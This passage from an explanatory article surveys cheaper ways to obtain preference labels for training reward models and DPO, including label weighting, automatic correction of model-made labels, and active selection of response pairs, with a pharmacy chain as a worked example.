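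*ResponseRank* later used MultiPref's human labels in another way, training a reward model to score the two responses further apart when all four people who judged a pair agreed. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by three points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. However, each pair needs four labels, so fewer pairs doesn't mean fewer labels. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear would be much cheaper, but it added only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

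*RLTHF* (2025) directly targets the mistakes a language model makes when labelling preference data. The language model labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. The method then treats the pairs where the reward model's predictions differ most from the labels as possible mistakes. It flips the most extreme of these labels automatically and sends the next most extreme to people. This can find labels that are inconsistent with the rest, but not a mistake that the language model makes every time, because the reward model will have learned that mistake too.

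Xu and colleagues offer a way to catch some confident mistakes. Among their model's high-confidence labels, they flagged those whose questions least resembled the ones it had verifiably answered correctly. On GSM8K, 83% of the flagged labels were wrong. The pharmacy chain could combine this method with a random check. Suppose its judge model votes unanimously on 7,000 pairs, and pharmacists check 200 of them at random and reject ten labels. The error rate is then about 5%, give or take three points, so roughly 350 of the 7,000 labels are wrong.

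In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, the small model that learns from 30% of the human labels and supplies the rest also gives each pair a weight of

$$C = 2\left(\sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \tfrac12\right)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are its scores for the chosen and rejected responses. A score difference of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.38, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. On average, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained this way beat its starting version 70.6% of the time, against 65.1% with all the human labels.

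That is surprising, because the small labelling models matched only 63% to 69% of the human labels they hadn't seen. A model's labels may be easier to learn from because they are more consistent than a crowd's. Another possible explanation is that a reward model judged the results, and its scores may agree more with the small model's labels than with people's. The method also gives more weight to easy pairs, so it would give little to the borderline questions that a pharmacist finds hardest.

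### Choosing which responses to compare

A developer can also save money by choosing which comparisons to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* collects answers to each prompt from 30 models and uses a reward model to estimate each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then applies a rule to pick two answers for labelling, and trains the reward model on the new labels before the next batch.

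The table shows how much each rule improved a Tulu 3 model trained with DPO, averaged over four benchmarks, and a reward model tested on RewardBench 2. All the rules used the same prompts, and a language model supplied the labels.

| How the rule picks two answers | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| The comparison with the most uncertain outcome | +1.6 | +29.7 |
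| Two answers that are both probably good | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| The largest quality gap that seems plausible | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Always Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected for a large gap improved the language model more than training on 60,000 selected at random. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match their performance when trained on a full dataset without active selection. Most of the language model's extra gain was on AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA. On maths and precise instructions, selecting for a large gap scored within two points of random selection.

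The last row, the method behind Olmo 3, matters most for a budget because it was the best rule for DPO and needs no labels. This suggests that a label adds almost nothing when the gap between two answers is obvious.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for the opposite choice, labelling near-ties, because they are the most ambiguous. The Bradley-Terry model supports this, because a single label carries information $p(1-p)$ about the difference between two responses' scores, where $p$ is the probability that one of them wins. That is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.05 when one response wins 95% of the time, so a near-tie gives about five times as much information. But this measures how precisely a label estimates one score difference, not how much a language model learns from imitating one answer and avoiding the other. In the table, comparing two good answers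 was worse than choosing pairs at random, even for the reward model.

Choosing which comparisons to label helps less when all the answers come from the model in training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of up to 7 billion parameters that generated their own answers during DPO. One method picked the prompts on which a model was most uncertain and then the answers it scored furthest apart. It gave no consistent improvement in win rate over picking at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. One likely reason the result differs from that of *ActiveUltraFeedback* is that a single model's answers resemble one another, so a selection rule has little to choose between. Selection did protect one weak model, Gemma 2B, which lost about ten points on general benchmarks when trained on randomly picked harmlessness pairs but none when trained on selected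 ones. The extra computing time would matter little to a developer whose labels take a pharmacist ten minutes each, but the lack of a consistent improvement would still be a reason not to use the method.

A model supplied the labels in all these experiments, so none of them shows which comparisons are worth a person's time. Selecting pairs with large reward gaps could even cause the pharmacy chain to miss the pairs it needs, because a general reward model may give similar scores to two responses that the chain's pharmacists consider very different. The chain could have two judges score its drafts, one using the chain's rules and one without them, and send pharmacists the pairs on which the judges disagree.
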